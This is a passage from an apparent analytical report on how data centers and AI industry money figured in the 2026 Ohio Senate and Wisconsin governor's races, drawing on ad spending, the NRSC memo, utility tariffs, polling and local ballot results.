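In late July Husted told an interviewer that the state should stop awarding the tax exemption and that data center companies had "earned that backlash" by failing to explain their benefits or to offer to pay local energy bills. He thought local governments and residents should decide what to build, with little role for Washington. He also introduced a Senate bill to encourage states to make the companies pay for their own power. The Cincinnati television station WCPO noted that he did so after Brown's ads had started. Brown replied that Husted could have put such protections in place when he helped run the state.

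Asked about his change of position, Husted said it was "not really a shift", because he had always wanted the companies to pay local property taxes and hire locally. His explanation is hard to accept for the tax exemption, which he had backed and now wanted to end. He aired no ads about data centers during the summer, so most viewers heard only Brown's version.

### The Republican committee's memo

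The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, sent leading AI companies a one-page memo dated 18 August and titled "Ohio Data Center Risk". Axios reported on the memo the next day. The committee wrote that data centers were weighing Husted down "more than any other thing in this race."

Gizmodo quoted the committee's evidence, which was that Brown had run three different television ads with a total of more than 6,000 rating points. A hundred points means that the average viewer in the target audience sees an ad once, so if the figure was for the whole state, that viewer had seen Brown's ads about 60 times. The committee also said that in its own polling, this attack worked much better than traditional ones because it told voters something new.

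The committee had some reason to exaggerate. It wanted the industry's help, which gave it a motive to tell the industry that data centers were the problem, and blaming them was easier than blaming the candidate or the president. *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs 2026) reported that the committee called the race a "dead heat", although Brown had an eight-point lead in two recent Fox News polls. But the document was private, and in it the committee was telling potential allies that their product was politically toxic. The document is decent evidence of what Republican strategists believed, but weaker evidence that they were right.

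The committee wanted the companies to explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one". It argued that candidates and parties couldn't repair a whole industry's reputation, and that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians elsewhere would avoid them. *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the memo as a plea for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign, and Signal Ohio read it the same way.

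### Did the campaign answer the memo?

Build American AI announced its campaign 13 days after the date on the memo, and its first recorded Ohio ads ran a week after that. The campaign's content also fits the memo. The ads described who benefits from data centers, and the launch message dealt with who should pay. The group also put more money into Ohio than into Kansas or Wisconsin.

There are other explanations for the timing of the ads and the choice of Ohio. Build American AI had been paying influencers to promote data centers since the spring, and Axios reported that technology companies were already rushing to prepare media campaigns when the memo went out. Roughly half of the television money went to Kansas and Wisconsin, which the memo did not cover. Any group that wanted to defend data centers before the midterms would probably have started around Labor Day and chosen Ohio.

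The group did roughly what the committee had asked AI companies to do, but there is no evidence that the committee's memo prompted the campaign, and neither side has publicly said that it did. The group told Axios that it was focusing on issues, not specific races, and Hunt confirmed only the amount of the spending. The memo was public from 19 August, so the group could have followed it without talking to the committee. Talking wouldn't necessarily have broken the law either, since federal limits on coordinating ads with a party generally don't cover ads that name no candidate or party.

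The ads may not have helped Husted. He was trying to distance himself somewhat from the industry, while the ads promoted what the industry had done for Ohioans. As in Kansas, they may also have kept voters thinking about an issue that favored the Democrat.

The $2.54 million Build American AI spent on television in Ohio was substantial for data center advertising but not for this race. From January to August, ads mentioning data centers in Senate races nationwide cost about $5.3 million, according to MPR News. Davis-Diver (2026) reported in *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* that cryptocurrency interests had spent $55 million to defeat Brown, more than 20 times Build American AI's television spending.

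### Tomorrow Together

In October, Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC that favors regulating AI, bought $2.5 million of ads against Husted and Roger Marshall, the Republican senator from Kansas, according to Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (23 October 2026). The group had launched in September. Its first big campaign was a $4 million effort against four House Republicans for siding with the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026).

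The Senate ads probably made the same accusation, but their wording, the split between the two states and the source of the money are unclear. The super PAC's reports to the FEC should name its donors. Tomorrow Together's ads were openly meant to defeat two senators, unlike Build American AI's ads in the same two states, which cost about $3.6 million.

### The projects, and who pays for their power

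Several of the largest AI companies had a direct interest in how Ohioans felt about data centers. Amazon was building a four-building campus near Trenton, in the southwest, and planned another with 18 buildings. Google was building a $500 million data center in Lima that had infuriated local people. Meta also had a project in the state. In August, OpenAI confirmed that it was behind what it called the biggest data center in America, at Piketon in southern Ohio.

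The Piketon project would have its own gas-fired power plant, one of the largest in the country. This is one way to keep the promise that companies will pay for their own electricity, but it creates a new problem with air pollution. At a crowded hearing in Millersport about another gas plant for a data center, union leaders from Columbus told residents that the work meant good jobs. Some residents groaned and pointed out that the union members wouldn't have to breathe the fumes.

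Ohio already had one of the country's first serious attempts to make data centers pay if they rely on the grid. AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus and much of the state's center and south, had stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in 2023 because it didn't have enough transmission lines for all of them. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a special tariff that allowed the utility to resume sign-ups. Large technology companies had argued for easier terms.

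The tariff applies to new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. Each must pay for at least 85% of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, so a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 pays for 85. This requirement lasts for up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full demand. Companies must also show that they can afford the commitment, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

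As a result, the requests waiting for AEP Ohio's approval fell within a few months from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some developers may have gone elsewhere, but many had probably asked for power at several sites while intending to build at one. When they drop the extra requests, the utility won't build lines for data centers that were never going to exist, and those data centers no longer count in the forecasts that help set prices in PJM's auctions.

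The tariff is encouraging but incomplete evidence that companies can cover their costs. It does a good job of protecting other customers from paying for lines to a data center that never opens, at least for 12 years, though such lines last for decades. Like other large-load tariffs, it does little about wholesale prices. AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own the power plants, so its customers still pay regional market prices.

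The tariff was also mandatory, and regulators imposed it eight months before companies signed the White House pledge. If Build American AI wanted an example of a state making companies pay, Ohio was arguably a better one than Georgia.

### The Senate result

With 98% of the expected vote counted, Brown had 2,301,042 votes (50%) and Husted 2,077,748 (45%), according to ABC News' *How Democrats flipped the Senate blue* (2026). Donald Trump had won Ohio by 11 points two years earlier.

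Zuckerman and Tobias (2026) wrote in *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio's 2026 U.S. Senate election* that data centers "played heavily" in the campaign. Voters were on Brown's side of the issue. When Fox News (2026) polled Ohio voters between 28 May and 1 June, 65% opposed an AI data center in their area (41% strongly) and 32% favored one (9% strongly). The poll predates Brown's ads, so they did not create this opposition.

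In the November exit polls, data centers were a major factor for over half of voters nationally, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed a local data center in every Senate battleground. Most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed but mostly voted Republican anyway, so people who called the issue a major factor may not have changed their vote because of it.

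Data centers therefore probably did not decide the race. *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances* (Stevenson 2026) reports that David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, said before the election that the biggest factor was the collapse in Trump's popularity. The results fit that explanation. Brown, who lost by a little under four points in 2024, improved his margin by about nine points in a year when Democrats also gained Senate seats in Texas and Kansas. Kansas is more Republican than Ohio, and data centers were much less visible in its Senate race, yet the Democrat there won by more than Brown did. The issue may have added to Brown's margin, but it isn't clear that he needed it to win.

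### The governor's race and the local ballots

Raw Story's *Sherrod Brown topples Husted as Ohio Republicans lose Senate and governor* (2026) reported that Republicans also lost the governorship. Their candidate, the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy, had repeatedly called the data center boom "a good thing" in 2025. By August 2026 he was promising a plan to give residents free electricity, and he told a private town hall that his views had changed quite a bit. He lost to Amy Acton, a Democrat. It is even harder to tell how much data centers contributed to this result than to the Senate result. Brown had made them central to his campaign against Husted, while the evidence for the governor's race is mostly about Ramaswamy's change of position.

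The local ballots are much better evidence, since people were voting on data centers and nothing else. Ohio had 21 of the country's 41 data center measures, spread over 18 communities, on top of 125 local moratoriums already in force. Rogelberg described these results, some of them from early or unofficial counts:

| Community | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trenton | Ban data centers | Passed, 80% to 20% |
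| Sunbury | Ban data centers using 25 megawatts or more | Passed |
| Pataskala | Ban large data centers | Passed |
| Wilmington | Keep the rezoning of four sites for a data center | Rejected, by around 80% |
| Ashville | Block a campus already under construction | Passed |
| Perry | Require financial guarantees and noise limits before granting tax breaks | Passed, with over 87% |

These places aren't a random sample of Ohio. Most had a project nearby or feared one, and a measure gets on the ballot because someone is angry enough to collect signatures or press the council. Still, the vote in Trenton was four to one after six weeks of ads about electricians and engineers, which leaves little doubt about what voters there wanted.

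Perry's result is the most interesting for Build American AI. Voters there set conditions for tax breaks rather than banning data centers, and the measure did better than Trenton's ban. Those conditions are close to the group's position that companies should pay their way and communities should benefit. The towns voted on different questions, so the comparison is only a hint that Ohioans could like the bargain the group described when they write the terms themselves.

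The bans may block less construction than their supporters hope. Trenton's ban targets Amazon's 18-building project and probably won't affect the four buildings already under construction nearby. The future of the possible Amazon project that prompted Sunbury's ban was also unclear after the vote.

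## Wisconsin: a governor's race in which both candidates criticized data centers

Wisconsin's nominees for governor spent August accusing each other of being too close to the data center industry. The Republican, Rep. Tom Tiffany, called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley". Crowley, the Democratic executive of Milwaukee County, replied that Tiffany had voted to stop states from regulating AI. Both wanted tighter rules, but neither supported a moratorium, although two thirds of voters did. Crowley won, leading by nearly 10 points with about 65% of the vote counted.

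### What Build American AI ran in Wisconsin

Donnelly and Takver found that Build American AI had ordered $1.5 million in television ads in Wisconsin. No breakdown by station or date has been published, so it is unclear which parts of the state saw the ads. The files of stations in Milwaukee, Madison, Green Bay and the smaller markets would show this, as would those of stations in Minneapolis and Duluth, which also reach parts of western and northern Wisconsin.

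Nobody has reported how much the group spent on Facebook ads in Wisconsin or who saw them. The wording of those ads is also uncertain. The ad about electricians and engineers cited Ohio's investment and job figures, so Wisconsin viewers presumably saw a different version.

The $1.5 million was a lot for advertising about data centers. Before the August primary, campaigns for governor and their allies had spent just over $1.7 million on broadcast ads mentioning data centers, according to AdImpact figures in NOTUS's *Data Centers Are Defining the Wisconsin Governor's Race*. Two committees supporting Crowley spent about $1.6 million of that, some of it on ads promising that he would "crack down on AI data centers". So television viewers had already seen Crowley presented as an opponent of the industry when Tiffany began portraying him as friendly to it.

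### The moratorium and the Democratic primary

Crowley dropped out of the Democratic primary, came back nine days later and won the nomination on 11 August, beating Francesca Hong, a state representative and democratic socialist, by fewer than 4,000 votes. Hong was the only candidate calling for a one-year moratorium on new AI data centers, which OPB reported had helped her build a broad coalition. Her support looked narrower in July, when the Marquette Law School Poll had her at 58% among very liberal primary voters but only 8% among moderates and conservatives, most of whom were still undecided.

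Crowley argued that a statewide moratorium would override towns that wanted a data center, perhaps on the site of a closed factory, and would do nothing about the data centers Wisconsin already had. The point about towns is fair, but the second is weaker because a state can pause new projects while regulating existing ones. Hong said in an interview for Wisconsin Public Radio's *Amid Data Center Attack Ads, Crowley Balances Union Support, Public Opinion* (2026) that the pause was meant to give the state time to put regulations in place.

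The primary is weak evidence of voters' views on data centers, because the result was close and the candidates differed on much else. Two fellows of a think tank, the Joseph Rainey Center for Public Policy, nevertheless thought it showed that those views were more nuanced than a choice for or against data centers (Smith and Patel (2026), in *What Wisconsin’s Democratic primary reveals about data center politics*). Polling from the following week is more useful. In Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026), 67% of registered voters favored banning data center construction for at least a year. Only 26% had a favorable opinion of Hong, who had campaigned on a moratorium, while 53% had an unfavorable opinion.

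### "Data Center David Crowley"

Tiffany began attacking Crowley over data centers within days of the primary. Wisconsin Examiner's *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor's Race Takes Off* (2026) quotes a statewide ad in which Tiffany's campaign warned of dry lakes and paved-over farms. His campaign also claimed in the ad that Crowley wouldn't roll back tax incentives and that "the people building" data centers had funded Crowley's campaign. Tiffany's campaign also circulated a video of Crowley saying that Wisconsin could become an AI and data hub for the entire globe.

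Crowley did say that. The claim about tax incentives was exaggerated. He had said only that the state shouldn't automatically repeal all of them and should check more rigorously whether taxpayers were getting enough in return. The claim about funding was literally true but misleading. It referred to construction unions, but the ad then said "Big Tech wins", so many viewers would have thought of Microsoft or OpenAI.

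Tiffany's record was no tougher. In January he had called data centers "exciting new technology", and he had recently accepted $5,000 from the lobbyist for the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition. He had also voted in the House for a 10-year ban on state AI regulation that never became law, and Crowley's campaign used that vote against him.

PBS Wisconsin's *Crowley, Tiffany and why data centers are a major 2026 issue* (2026) gave several reasons for Tiffany to choose this subject. It let him talk about farmland to rural voters, and it was new enough that neither party was yet identified with it. It might also persuade some of Hong's supporters to stay home, and it drew attention away from Donald Trump. The drawback was that Trump loved data centers. Tiffany dealt with this by pointing out that the president also opposed converting farmland to other uses. Then, on 31 August, Trump told the country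 to "let Data Reign".

There is little sign that the attack split the Democrats. In Marquette's August survey, conducted as the attack was starting, 98% of Democrats who liked Hong planned to vote for Crowley and none for Tiffany, though they were less enthusiastic about voting than those who liked Crowley. In October, 98% of likely Democratic voters still backed Crowley (Conway, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%*). Voters also thought Crowley would do more than Tiffany about data centers, the opposite of what the nickname was meant to suggest.

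### What the two candidates proposed

FOX6's *Wisconsin governor race* (2026) and Wisconsin Examiner set out the candidates' policies, which were much closer than their ads.

| | Tiffany | Crowley |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Opposed | Opposed |
| State tax breaks | End all of them, including current ones | Review them, and require benefits to the state |
| Local consent | Communities have the final say | Communities have the final say |
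| Electricity | Data centers pay any costs they create | Data centers pay the full cost of infrastructure, energy and public services |
| Nondisclosure agreements with local governments | Ban them | Ban them |
| Other conditions | Protect productive farmland | Use union labor, encourage companies to bring their own clean energy, and make them contribute to a state energy-efficiency fund |

Tiffany said there should be no new data centers without his standards. Taken literally, that would stop construction until the state had adopted all of them, which is close to a moratorium. He didn't call it that, and the legislature might have adopted the standards quickly.

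The candidates disagreed mainly about the tax break, and the Republican's position on it was the greater threat to the industry's finances. A Republican legislature had passed the tax break and the outgoing Democratic governor, Tony Evers, had signed it. *Winning the AI Race*, by the University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers Guo and Seshadri, reports that the state's Legislative Fiscal Bureau expects Wisconsin to lose $1.5 billion in sales tax while companies build the data centers, then $369 million a year once four certified projects are operating. The paper recommends that the state keep the promises it has already made but certify no more projects.

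### The building trades

Among the unions in Tiffany's ad, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and the Wisconsin Pipe Trades Association each gave Crowley's campaign $86,000, and unions of operating engineers, carpenters and steamfitters each gave five-figure sums. The electrical workers' union openly described data centers as a historic source of well-paid skilled work. Crowley, the son of a union electrician, wanted data centers built only with union labor.

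Other unions were warier, partly because AI might eliminate their members' jobs. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, had passed a resolution calling on technology companies to promise to pay their share of energy and water costs. Crowley's position could appeal to both groups because it combined rules for data centers with construction work for the building trades.

The unions' case resembled Build American AI's, but it came from identifiable people with members in the state. Construction accounted for half of Wisconsin's new non-farm jobs as large data centers went up in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam (Schulz, 2026, *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash*). Guo and Seshadri also counted at least $1.6 billion in related orders for Wisconsin manufacturers, which supply data centers around the country. Those orders may continue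 after any one site is built, so they are arguably a better answer than construction jobs to the complaint that the work is temporary.

### Port Washington and the other projects

The Port Washington data center, a joint project of OpenAI, Oracle and the developer Vantage Data Centers, is projected to cost $15 billion. In October 2025, when Vantage was planning an $8 billion version, the Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) reported proposed local tax breaks of $450 million.

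Microsoft was building a complex in Mount Pleasant worth about $7 billion, and Meta was building in Beaver Dam. In 2017 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn planned a huge factory in Mount Pleasant with Trump's enthusiastic support, but the plan failed. People who remember that have good reason to be skeptical of advertisements about jobs.

Most of the announced investment was too far along for a moratorium to stop. Guo and Seshadri valued announced projects at $46 billion, of which at least $36 billion was operating, under construction or committed. Another $9.6 billion was pending or paused, including $8 billion in Janesville. They opposed a two-year moratorium and estimated that if it permanently drove away half of the $9.6 billion, Wisconsin would lose $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion in economic output over 10 years.

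That estimate helps both sides, because it supports Crowley's point that a moratorium would not affect the biggest projects but also makes the economic damage look modest for a state of six million people. However, it covers only projects that companies had announced, and a moratorium might discourage others.

### Who pays for the power

State regulators expect Wisconsin's peak electricity demand to rise from 14.2 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 20 in 2032. Three large data centers account for about 72% of the increase. They would add more than 4 gigawatts, nearly 30% of the state's current peak demand.

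The Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, issued an order in April 2026 to protect other customers from the cost of serving data centers. Guo and Seshadri called the order a substantial protection but warned that regulators could weaken it and that it doesn't apply statewide. They calculated that if other customers had to cover a quarter of the costs, and data centers were responsible for 40% of the utility's new spending, a typical household would pay another $8 to $10 a month and a factory using 100 gigawatt-hours a year would pay about $1.3 million more. If data centers were responsible for 25% of the new spending, the increases would be $5 to $6 a month for the household and about $0.8 million for the factory.

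Both nominees had promised to prevent such increases. The obvious way to do that would be a state law covering every utility, which Guo and Seshadri recommended.

### The Marquette polls

The Marquette Law School Poll asked registered voters about data centers five times before the campaign started. It told them that several large ones were under construction or proposed in Wisconsin, and asked whether the benefits outweighed the costs or the reverse, "even if neither is exactly right".

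| Survey | Costs outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh costs | Republicans saying costs | Independents saying costs | Democrats saying costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 55% | 44% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| February 2026 | 70% | 29% | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| March 2026 | 69% | 30% | 62% | 69% | 77% |
| July 2026 | 76% | 22% | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| August 2026 | 78% | 21% | 64% | 80% | 94% |

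Marquette interviewed 846 people in October 2025, 838 in July and 891 in August, with margins of error of 4 to 4.5 points. The change from July to August is too small to mean much, but the rise since October is clear.

The October question was slightly different because it also mentioned that Microsoft had just abandoned a Wisconsin project after community opposition. If that reminder of other people's objections had any effect, it probably made respondents more negative, so the true increase since then may be larger than the table suggests.

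About two thirds of the increase had happened by February, long before Tiffany's ads. Charles Franklin, the poll's director, called it one of the most sudden shifts in the survey's 14 years (Marquette Law School (2026)). Democrats and Republicans had nearly identical views in October 2025, but by August they were 30 points apart. Most Republicans still thought the costs were greater, and 53% of them supported a one-year ban on construction.

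Marquette's question had no neutral option. In a mid-August League of American Workers poll, 15% of respondents had a favorable view of data centers and 66% an unfavorable one, according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Upends Swing State Governor’s Race*. About a fifth had no clear view, and an advertiser might have had more success persuading them.

In August, only 5% of Marquette's respondents chose data centers as the most important issue and another 7% as the second most important, while 43% chose inflation and the cost of living. This may understate the issue's importance, because someone worried about an electricity bill could reasonably have answered "cost of living". Data centers also mattered much more in some places than in the state as a whole. When the Wisconsin Rapids Planning Commission heard comments on a proposed data center, nobody spoke in favor (Martinez (2026),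 in *Wisconsin voters hate data centers*).

Marquette surveyed the state again on 14–22 October, after Build American AI's campaign had run for weeks. It interviewed 818 registered voters, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The main findings on data centers concerned which candidate would do more about them. August's 78% is therefore a baseline for the campaign and does not show its effect.

### What the group could gain

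Both nominees already agreed with Build American AI that companies should cover their costs and communities should have a choice, and neither would have stopped construction outright, so the group didn't need either of them to defend the industry. It also had no obvious favorite. Tiffany had voted for the federal ban on state AI rules that the group's allies wanted, but Crowley was more likely to preserve the tax break. Of the three states, Wisconsin therefore best supports the group's claim that it was promoting an issue rather than a candidate.

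Voters were a bigger problem for the industry than the nominees. Since 67% of them favored a one-year ban, a future governor or legislature could easily decide that opposing one wasn't worth the trouble. Ads that made voters somewhat less hostile could help prevent that, especially before the 2027 legislative sessions. They might also help with local councils, since both nominees wanted to give communities the final say.

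Wisconsin was a hard place to change minds. The two best-known politicians on the ballot were both telling voters that data centers needed restraining, and their ads gave people no reason to believe a more favorable account from a group with anonymous donors. The building trades could argue more credibly that data centers bring jobs, but their preferred candidate was promising a crackdown.

### The result

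Tiffany conceded on election night (MPR News, *Democrat David Crowley declares victory in Wisconsin governor's race over Trump ally*, 2026). Crowley led 54.8% to 45.2% in the partial count and won despite being heavily outspent (Ross, *Crowley beats Tiffany to become first Black governor in Wisconsin history*, 2026).

Data centers probably did not decide the race. The candidates' policies were similar, and few voters ranked the issue first. Crowley had also led among likely voters in every Marquette survey since the primary, by 5 points in August, 3 in September and 7 in October. In October, voters also preferred him on healthcare costs and education, and only 37% approved of Trump's performance. Crowley's advantage on data centers may have helped him a little, or it may have reflected what people already thought of the parties. Wisconsin had no Senate race, so the exit polls on data centers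 from the Senate battlegrounds don't show whether the issue affected the governor's race.

A local vote could provide better evidence of what people wanted. Guo and Seshadri treated a referendum in Janesville as crucial to the $8 billion project there, but the result of the vote is unclear.

For companies already building in Wisconsin, Crowley's victory removed the immediate threat to their tax break. Tiffany had promised to end it, while Crowley had promised to review it.

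## Competing advertising, and whether the campaign worked

Build American AI ordered about $5.1 million of television ads in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. During the general election, campaigns and outside groups nationwide spent $173 million on ads about data centers, nearly all of them hostile. No good evidence shows that the group's campaign changed opinion or votes, but ads like these usually have small effects, which the available polls and election results could easily miss.

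### Candidates' ads about data centers

Democrats spent $140 million of the $173 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million, according to the AdImpact data that Otterbein and Thompson reported. About $95 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, so viewers in Ohio and Wisconsin, two of the group's three states, were among those who heard the most criticism of data centers. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million and Republicans spent nothing.

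AdImpact found no commercial that made an overtly positive case for data centers, even though Build American AI had been advertising on at least 16 Ohio stations for weeks. AdImpact probably looked only at ads connected to a race, which the group's ads were not. If so, the $173 million figure also leaves out the industry's own advertising.

The total may exaggerate how much viewers heard about data centers, because an ad may mention them only briefly. MPR News described an August ad for David Crowley in Wisconsin, which a committee spent $634,795 to air. The ad promised lower costs, affordable housing and an end to data centers making energy bills "skyrocket".

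Spending was split more evenly between the parties before the general election. NPR analyzed AdImpact's data and found that campaigns and outside groups had spent over $45 million from January to August on ads mentioning data centers, about $22 million of it for Republicans and $21 million for Democrats. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia, where several ads attacked Burt Jones, a Republican candidate for governor who lost a primary runoff in June.

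AdImpact's own count for about the same period was only $7.6 million. The two totals must measure different things, since NPR put the Georgia governor's race alone at $12.8 million. Both counts rose quickly over the summer. NPR found 62 ads mentioning data centers in June and about 164 in August. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites an Absecon Group analysis that found more than 700 candidates had also advertised online by late September.

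Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with Democratic ads about "tech accountability". In *The AI Election* (2026), the group argued that campaigns test a message before spending heavily on it, so the number that chose this one was strong evidence of its appeal. That is reasonable, but campaigns also copy each other, and a message can do well in testing without changing many votes.

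Republicans had been testing answers to these attacks, and a party operative told NPR that the most popular was that data centers were acceptable as long as they paid for their own energy. Build American AI said much the same at its launch, so it had probably picked the industry's best argument, although its Ohio ad was about jobs.

### The rest of the industry's ads

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft, Google and Meta, addressed household bills more directly. Since 2024 it had been setting up advocacy groups in eight states under the name America Connects. OPB reported in July that seven state groups, including Connected Ohio, were running nearly identical ads on television and social media. The Oregon version showed a family cooking, a nurse and a business owner, and ended with the line that data centers were "committed to paying their costs, so Oregon families don't".

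That wording is easier to defend than the coalition's claim elsewhere that data centers were already paying, because a company can be committed to paying a cost while households are still covering it.

It is unclear how much Connected Ohio spent. Federal records showed no television spending by the group as of late July, although its ads were airing in Ohio by the fall. Its counterpart in North Carolina spent nearly $370,000 on more than 740 ads in about a month. Moore found that the coalition's ads in five states, none of them Kansas, Ohio or Wisconsin, had almost 54 million YouTube views. One person can account for many views.

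The coalition reported only about $4.6 million in operating revenue for 2024 and spent a little over $250,000 on advertising. Its members or other donors presumably provided more for the state campaigns. Spokespeople for Oregon Connects would not say who was paying for the ads in Oregon.

Meta had begun its own television campaign in late 2025, with ads about Altoona, Iowa, a small town where it has a data center. The New York Times reported that Meta spent $6.4 million on the ads in November and December, and that they ran in Washington, DC, and several state capitals. Meta evidently wanted legislators to see them. Both its ads and Build American AI's presented data centers as a source of work for ordinary people.

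| Advertiser | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI, in the three states | $5.1 million | Television orders in stations' files up to 24 October |
| Build American AI, for everything it does | $50 million | Cash in the bank in August, not a campaign budget |
| North Carolina Connects | $370,000 | Television spending in about a month |
| Meta | $6.4 million | Tracked television spending in two months of 2025 |
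| Campaigns and outside groups, January to August | Over $45 million | Tracked spending on ads mentioning data centers |
| Campaigns and outside groups, general election | $173 million | Tracked spending on ads about data centers |

Campaigns and outside groups spent about 34 times as much nationally as Build American AI did on television in its three states. In Ohio, Democrats alone outspent it by about 11 to 1. These ratios are rough because AdImpact's totals and the stations' files don't cover the same kinds of advertising.

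Ohio got about half of the group's television money, but Kansas got the most for its population. The orders come to about 37 cents per resident in Kansas, 25 cents in Wisconsin and 21 cents in Ohio. Kansas might therefore be the best place to look for an effect, but no pollster appears to have asked Kansans the same question about data centers before and after the ads.

### The AI networks' spending on candidates

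The AI industry's two main political networks, Leading the Future and its rival Public First, spent much more on candidates. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), they put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Fortune (2026) gave a higher total for that race, perhaps because it included more committees. It reported $19 million from pro-safety super PACs for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him.

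Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future gained little from the result, since Lasher had cosponsored the same AI safety law and also supported a moratorium on data centers (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that its attacks had helped him. But Calvin was sympathetic to Bores, and the millions spent supporting Bores must have helped too.

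Sledge compared spending reported to the FEC with independent ratings of how close each race was. He found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. That percentage appears to be of all their direct spending, including the primaries. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that the networks had spent $8.5 million on the general election, and adding the primaries brings the total to $59.2 million. If so, contested races received about $3 million, which is only 5% of the total but about a third of the general election spending.

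Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, gives a similar share for Leading the Future alone. By 26 October, the network had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31% of it (about $2.3 million) on competitive races. Its only competitive race was the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican, Darline Graham.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two super PACs linked to Leading the Future eventually spent much more than that to help Graham, a total of $4.8 million. It also reports that she lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Build American AI's new super PAC, Building the Future, accounted for about half of the $4.8 million. The full amount was only 6% of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races during the cycle.

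White (2026) wrote in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won safe races, but most of the super PACs' money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. This record is a poor guide to what the money achieved, because candidates in safe seats would have won without it, and many Republicans in close races would probably have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats.

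### Public First and Anthropic

Public First, which favors stronger AI safeguards, has the reverse structure of Leading the Future. Its main body, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that funds super PACs. According to Koltai, it gave $15.4 million to a super PAC supporting Democrats, $7.9 million to one supporting Republicans and $1 million to one supporting both parties.

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, gave Public First Action $40 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million. Sledge reported that Anthropic had barred its money from being spent on elections. That seems to conflict with the $24.3 million the nonprofit gave to super PACs, unless the restriction covered only part of Anthropic's money or the super PAC money came from other donors. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't easily check.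 Even under a strict restriction, Anthropic's money could have indirectly helped the nonprofit spend on elections by covering other costs and freeing up other donations.

Both networks adapted their ads to the audience, praising or criticizing Trump accordingly and often not mentioning AI. Public First competed more with Build American AI's campaign for a national AI law than with its data center ads, which mostly competed with candidates' attacks.

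### Did unpopularity push the industry toward issue ads?

Several people thought the AI networks had pulled back from close races because the networks were unpopular. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data center build-out. A rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, paid for a poll of over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, and about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. Few people, however, would admit to liking a candidate more because of such support. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

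Voters' dislike of the industry's agenda may not be the whole explanation. Public First supported tighter regulation, which was the more popular position, so it should have had less reason to hold back. But it spent nothing on the general election until late October and only $1.1 million by October 26. It might still have worried that voters would object to any AI company's money.

The networks also had an ordinary reason to concentrate on primaries. In a district that one party always wins, the winner of that party's primary is effectively elected to Congress, and relatively few people vote in that primary. Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the networks might simply want a few friends in Congress who could block regulation.

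The evidence that the industry moved from candidate ads to issue ads is weaker. Build American AI had launched a $10 million issue campaign in November 2025, months before the primaries, so issue ads were not a new tactic. Leading the Future's network still reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election, so much of the money it held back from candidates had not gone to issue ads either. Build American AI also announced a new super PAC for candidates on the same day as the data center campaign.

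Unpopularity probably made the networks more cautious about close races. It explains the data center campaign more directly, because data centers had become unpopular and the industry wanted somebody to defend them.

### Polls and ballot measures

Voters were still hostile to data centers after weeks of the group's ads. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. In the November exit polls, large majorities in the Senate battlegrounds also opposed local data centers.

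None of these results can be compared directly with a poll from before the campaign, because the pollsters asked different questions. Annenberg's summer survey would be a good baseline, but no later round appears to have been published. A national survey would also be a poor way to measure the effect of ads in three states. Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin have about 6% of the US population, so if the ads lowered opposition there by two points, the national figure would fall by only about 0.1 points.

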